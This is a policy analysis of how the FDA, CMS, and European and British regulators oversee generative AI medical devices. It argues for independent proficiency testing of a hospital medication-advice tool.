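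The FDA revised its guidance on decision support software in January 2026. It had treated software that offers one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA still considers whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it. The enoxaparin dose for a patient with failing kidneys is a fair example of a question with one appropriate answer, so the change makes FDA review of the medication tool even less likely.

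The FDA also leaves low-risk wellness products alone, and in January it widened that group. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users wellness advice based on their readings, and said it did not need to submit the feature for review. General chatbots are also outside the FDA's oversight, although many people ask them about their health.

Almost no generative AI has been through FDA review. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but, according to an HHS spokesperson, none that used generative AI. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, disagrees. Its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, in which a language model conducts the conversation while a fixed protocol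 determines what happens. Whether that counts as a generative AI device depends partly on the definition.

The usual route to market is part of the difficulty. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that most AI devices came through the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A company with the first generative AI device of its kind has little to compare it with. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that nobody wanted to be the guinea pig.

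### What makers must do after a sale

The maker of a medical device must report to the FDA within 30 days any death or serious injury the device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals have a similar duty, with a deadline of ten working days. The maker must also investigate complaints, tell the FDA about most corrections that reduce a risk to health, and run a quality system. Since February 2026, that system has had to follow the international standard ISO 13485. For some higher-risk devices, the FDA can also order a formal study once the device is on the market.

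Most of these duties begin when somebody notices a problem. Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the quality rules require a maker to verify a released device again after changing its design, but a generative AI device may drift without any distinct change. No general rule requires makers to have their devices tested periodically by an outside body. If the medication tool is not a device, its vendor has none of these duties. If a hospital pharmacist then discovered that the tool had been recommending too much enoxaparin, no federal device rule would require the hospital to report it.

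A maker must normally submit a device to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This would be very slow for software that may change every month. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain changes in advance. In the plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make, describes how it will test and release each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

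If the medication tool were a device, its plan might let the vendor move to a newer release of the same foundation model if it did no worse on the 300 saved cases. An outside operator would make the plan more convincing, because the vendor would neither write nor hold the cases. The plan would be less useful for changes that the vendor does not control. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that updates to foundation models, retrieval methods and instructions may be hard to specify in advance. The plan would also not cover a hospital uploading a new policy on blood thinners.

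### Two years of consultation

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to generative AI devices. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that after the meeting the device makers' trade group AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers before and after sale were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

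On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the agency wanted ways to detect changes in both a device's inputs and its outputs. Trade groups replied that makers should rely on their existing quality systems. One of them, AdvaMed, warned that "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" would risk undermining patient safety and innovation, according to Healthcare Dive. AdvaMed is right that no single monitoring method suits every device, but quality systems are weakest when a device's design has not changed, so they do not answer the FDA's question about drift.

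The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices. Much of the worry at the meeting concerned products that the FDA does not regulate. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. According to Mondaq, the FDA's examples included an app that gives anxious patients a daily coping exercise, and the agency would not enforce the device rules against it because the risk is low.

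### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, the FDA's device centre published a 30-page discussion paper on generative AI devices, with 26 questions and a comment deadline of 19 October. According to the agency's summary, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal authority to carry out the paper's ideas. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit the existing process but those for monitoring afterwards may need new authority.

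Formal policy may be years away. Covington points out that key guidance documents came several years after the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019. The new paper does not settle which generative AI tools are devices, and the medication tool would probably remain exempt even if the FDA adopted every idea in the paper. The ideas still matter to anyone designing a PT scheme, because they are the fullest account of how the agency might judge a language model, and several closely resemble proficiency testing.

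**Risk.** The FDA suggests grading each function of a device on two axes. One measures how directly the function leads to action, and the other how badly a wrong output could hurt somebody. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis:

- Information that does not direct anyone, such as a score for future heart disease.
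- Information that directs an action, such as strong advice to seek emergency care.
- Action under a professional's supervision.
- Fully autonomous action.

In the FDA's examples, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash carries little risk, while advice on adjusting insulin carries a lot, although both are only information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than autonomously ordering a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. The FDA also recognises that a conversation can drift from general information towards instructions, and that sending too many people to hospital does harm, as does sending too few.

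The medication tool's answers would fall in several places on this grid. An enoxaparin dose for a patient with failing kidneys directs an action that could cause a serious bleed, while advice on whether to take a tablet with food is close to the bottom corner. A PT operator could use the grid to choose its dangerous cases, which would be more transparent than relying on a panel's instinct.

The grid is less developed as a basis for regulation. Covington notes that the FDA does not say how much testing each part of the grid would require, or how the grid corresponds to the three existing device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) adds that makers and reviewers have no consistent way to place a product on either axis. It warns that sharp lines between categories would tempt makers to design their products around them.

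**Competency.** The FDA would judge a generative AI device before sale somewhat as medicine judges a doctor. Nobody can test every question a language model might receive, just as no exam covers every patient a doctor might meet. The maker would therefore first run the device through a large set of benchmark tests, then confirm that it works in realistic clinical conditions. Innolitics gives the most detailed account of the ten abilities that the benchmarks might cover. The table lists them alongside the test cases for the medication tool.

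| Ability | What the FDA would look for | What a PT round for the medication tool would test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Timely escalation, without false reassurance or needless alarm | Whether the tool says to call rheumatology before Monday in the naproxen case, and stays calm in its twin |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, without refusing proper questions | Little, unless the operator adds questions about children |
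| Admitting uncertainty | No false confidence about disputed or outdated facts | Cases on guidance that has recently changed |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, interactions, special groups | Most cases |
| Gathering information | Finding what is missing, not settling on an answer too early | Whether the tool finds naproxen in a scanned note |
| Calculation | Doses for weight and kidney function, unit conversions | The enoxaparin cases |
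| Communication | Clear language, and no encouragement of blind trust | Very little, since no real doctor acts on the answer |
| Consistency | Similar answers on repeated runs and rewordings | The ten hidden duplicates |
| Fairness between groups | Performance by demographic group, dialect and literacy | Too few cases for one hospital, perhaps enough over several rounds |
| Acting as an agent | Safe planning, and a human check before irreversible steps | Nothing, unless the tool places orders |

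A round of 100 medication cases would test six of the ten abilities directly and three more only slightly. The FDA expects to choose among the ten based on a device's use and risk, so failing to test agency, for example, would not matter for a tool that only answers questions.

For the second stage, clinical confirmation, the FDA describes five methods, with increasing patient exposure. The maker could run the device on past patients' data, run it silently beside routine care (shadow deployment), use actors as patients, ask clinicians to judge its work on real cases, or carry out a prospective study. The FDA does not expect a prospective study for every device. For outputs without a single right answer, it suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a clinical panel or with "a median clinician in practice". That resembles the idea of basing the PT pass mark on hospital pharmacists'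 scores.

Lenz doubts that the new vocabulary adds much, since benchmarking and clinical confirmation amount to the verification and validation that device makers already do. She also sees a gap in the FDA's discussion, which does not cover how to write design requirements for a generative device. Makers should derive their pass marks from those requirements.

Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is considering whether qualified independent third parties could help with benchmarking, keep the test data, carry out parts of the assessment or act as expert judges. According to Innolitics, the FDA would want judges, including language models used as judges, to be independent of both the device maker and the company behind the foundation model. The FDA also recognises that models may have trained on public benchmarks and that leading models may already score near the top on them.

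A proficiency testing operator that writes new cases and keeps them secret would address most of these concerns, and every maker would face the same test. But the FDA would evaluate the final device "as configured and intended to be deployed", and it holds the maker responsible. Hospital B's tool would therefore be covered by its vendor's pass even though it is missing laboratory results, unless the FDA or someone else extended the test to each hospital.

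The FDA is considering three ways to monitor devices after sale: repeating the benchmarks against fixed thresholds, having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift. These correspond closely to proficiency testing rounds, the pharmacists' weekly reading and the control charts, respectively. A proficiency testing round might also serve as the baseline for a modified device, since the FDA suggests retesting it on the same abilities it demonstrated before sale.

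The FDA has not decided who would do all this, and asks how to divide the work among makers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and standards bodies. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, expects the agency may rely heavily on companies to report on themselves. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the same outlet that vendors should ensure their products keep working well but that "that's not always happening". The FDA also asks whether supervising AI agents could do some of the monitoring, and acknowledges that somebody would have to evaluate them too. Language models make many of the same mistakes as one another, so a supervising model would be a poor substitute for an answer key written by people.

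The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues strongly that it should. The firm says a study before sale tests one version on one population and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics sells help with FDA submissions and monitoring systems, and its clients would benefit from the change, but its point about the narrowness of studies before sale is sound.

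The danger is in the first weeks. Suppose the vendor of the medication tool tests it on 100 cases before release and finds two serious errors. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true rate could be as high as 7 percent. If the vendor releases the tool to all 40 hospitals at once, their staff ask it 56,000 questions in the first week. An error rate of 7 percent instead of 2 percent would mean 2,800 extra serious errors that week, although doctors would catch some of them.

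If the vendor instead started at two hospitals, and their pharmacists read 500 of that week's 2,800 answers, they would find about 35 serious errors rather than the expected ten. The vendor could then stop after about 140 more serious errors than expected. This reading would take each hospital's pharmacist about a full working week. Accepting more uncertainty before sale therefore looks reasonable if the release is small and somebody other than the seller reads the answers. If either condition is missing, patients bear the risk that the company has avoided.

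Lenz is sceptical that the FDA will go through with it. The agency has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. However, it is already trying something close in a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from authorisation before sale while they collect data on their digital health products in real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

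Most makers of generative AI devices will build on another company's foundation model and may know little about it. The FDA therefore proposes voluntary master files. The foundation-model company would give the agency confidential information about its model's design, training data, known weaknesses, test results and commitments to announce updates. With permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own submission without seeing the contents. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to a maker of gel capsules who tells the FDA what is in them but does not tell every drug company that uses them.

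A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would remain responsible for the finished product. The FDA recognises that model companies have limited incentive to disclose. The commitment to announce updates would be the most valuable part of the file to a PT scheme, because an operator could run its saved cases when the model changed. For an operator to learn of an update, the model company would have to notify its customers as well as the FDA, and those customers would have to pass the notice on.

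### The comments, and who wants outside tests

The FDA had received more than 500 comments, many with competing advice, by the time RAPS published *GenAI*, its report on the consultation. Few of the best-known groups have taken a clear position on independent testing.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, foundation-model companies and health systems, filed its comment on 19 October. It supports rigorous evaluation but wants industry and standards bodies to develop the methods with the FDA. It rejects tests of general "competency", which might imply that a device has human-like ability. It prefers tests of particular tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, that also identify where a system is unreliable.

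The second objection would hardly apply to a PT scheme, since a round of medication cases tests one defined use and the scheme reports the common and dangerous cases separately. The first is harder to accept. Companies know their products well and can help define the tasks, but if they also help write the cases or set the pass mark, the scheme has the conflict of interest that independence is supposed to remove.

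In a letter on AI policy, AdvaMed preferred consensus standards to new frameworks for third-party evaluation, and it wanted the FDA to remain the only federal regulator of AI devices. This leaves some common ground with supporters of third-party evaluation, because a consensus standard can describe how to run an independent test, as ISO/IEC 17043 does for laboratories. If AdvaMed's members were prepared to help write such a standard for language models, the remaining dispute would be about who runs the test.

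The clearest support for outside testing has come from laboratory medicine, in the College of American Pathologists' February letter and the ADLM's July brief. Lawyers have raised a problem for both camps. According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, because states regulate the practice of medicine.

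### CMS and the edge of the laboratory

CMS already has what a PT scheme for AI would need, such as approved programmes, grading rules and graduated penalties. But CLIA defines a laboratory as a facility that examines materials derived from the human body in order to diagnose, prevent or treat disease, and a patient's chart is not such a material. CMS could probably extend PT to a language model that a laboratory uses to interpret its own results, because the laboratory is responsible for what it reports. To extend PT to the medication tool on a ward, CMS would need Congress to change the law, or would have to use another power, such as its conditions for hospitals that treat Medicare patients.

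A recent court case shows the risk of stretching old laws to cover new activities. Many laboratories design tests for their own use, called laboratory-developed tests. The FDA had long held that these were medical devices but mostly chose not to regulate them. In May 2024, it issued a rule to phase out that practice. Laboratories sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down. He held that the tests are professional services, not devices, and that Congress had chosen to regulate such services through CLIA. The FDA did not appeal and withdrew the rule that September.

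Under the rough division the ruling describes, the FDA oversees test kits that companies sell to many laboratories, and CMS oversees the laboratories that run those kits or devise their own tests. A bill called the Enhancing CLIA Act of 2026 would, judging by its name, work on the CMS side. A clinical language model does not fit either side well, because the vendor's product resembles a kit but each hospital adds its own documents, settings and data connections.

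A hospital that built its own medication tool from a foundation model might argue, as the laboratories did, that it was providing a service and not selling a device. The argument might fail, since Congress has written rules for software into the device law and has never passed an equivalent of CLIA for hospital software. If it succeeded, nobody would oversee the tool, whereas CLIA still covered laboratory-developed tests after the FDA's rule was struck down.

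### Monitoring duties in Europe and Britain

European rules cover more software because they have no broad exemption like the American one for software that supports doctors. Under the EU's medical device regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a device in at least the second-lowest of four risk classes. The maker of such a device needs approval from a notified body, a private organisation that a government has designated to assess devices. The notified body must also visit the maker unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of its products. This is the closest these rules come to a blind test, but it does not include visits to the hospitals that use the software.

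Since 16 June 2025, makers selling devices in Great Britain must run a monitoring system throughout a device's life and report most serious incidents within 15 days, down from 30 in many cases. Many software products there are still in the lowest risk class, which makers can certify themselves.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's deadline for reporting a serious incident | 30 days, or 5 working days if it needs urgent action | 15 days, or 10 after a death | 15 days, or 10 after a death |
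| Regular safety reports to review | None for most devices | Every one or two years above the lowest class | Every one to three years, depending on class |
| Is a medication tool for doctors a device? | Probably not | Probably | Probably, often in the lowest class |
| Regular outside test on unknown cases | No | No | No |

The EU's AI Act will add duties for AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. The maker will have to collect data on the system's performance throughout its life. The hospital will have to monitor the system in use, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the maker about risks. These rules were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed loosening parts of the device regulation. The operator of a PT scheme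 could take test answers from the logs that hospitals will have to keep.

Britain may go further. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a commission on AI in healthcare in September 2025. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73 percent of the 761 responses to its call for evidence disagreed that the current framework was sufficient. Respondents to such calls are rarely typical, but the commission reached a similar view.

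The independent commission led by NHS doctors published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It wants new AI models to be authorised in stages, which it compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). A model would begin under close supervision and be authorised for wider use if it performed well. The commission also recommends continuous monitoring in real use, a public record of safety information for each device and stronger enforcement powers for the regulator.

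Staged authorisation works like starting the medication tool at two hospitals, and PT could be one of the tests for moving up a stage. A public record would be a natural place to publish each product's scores. The government has not yet responded formally. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the National Health Service has the capacity and skills to monitor these tools. Finding that capacity and those skills would also be difficult for hospitals reading 25 answers a week.

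### Licensing AI as a practitioner

Some American proposals would treat a clinical AI more like a doctor than a device. The FDA draws on this work in its competency idea and, according to Innolitics, cites a licensure framework that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in JAMA in 2026. Under full licensure, an AI would have to pass examinations, practise under supervision within a defined scope and be re-evaluated periodically, and it could lose its licence.

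The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2025, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state allowed it and the FDA had authorised the system. In January 2026, Utah began a narrower experiment that allowed an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew some routine prescriptions, with doctors checking the early ones.

A licence would solve one problem that PT alone cannot, because somebody could revoke it. It would also let a regulator approve the medication tool for adults' doses and prohibit its use for questions about children. But a doctor's licence belongs to one person, whose knowledge changes slowly and who carries it between hospitals, while a language model can change overnight and runs in 40 places at once, each with different records and policies. A licence for the product would not reveal Hospital B's missing laboratory results,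 and licensing each installation would be much the same as enrolling each hospital in a PT scheme.

Holding clinical AI to the standard set for doctors would also be less demanding than it sounds. American states license doctors after examinations and supervised training, but they normally renew the licence without another examination, relying mainly on continuing education and complaints. Copying that for AI would produce a hard test before release and very little testing afterwards. Laboratory proficiency testing, which is repeated three times a year, is a better model for a product whose foundation model may change between rounds.
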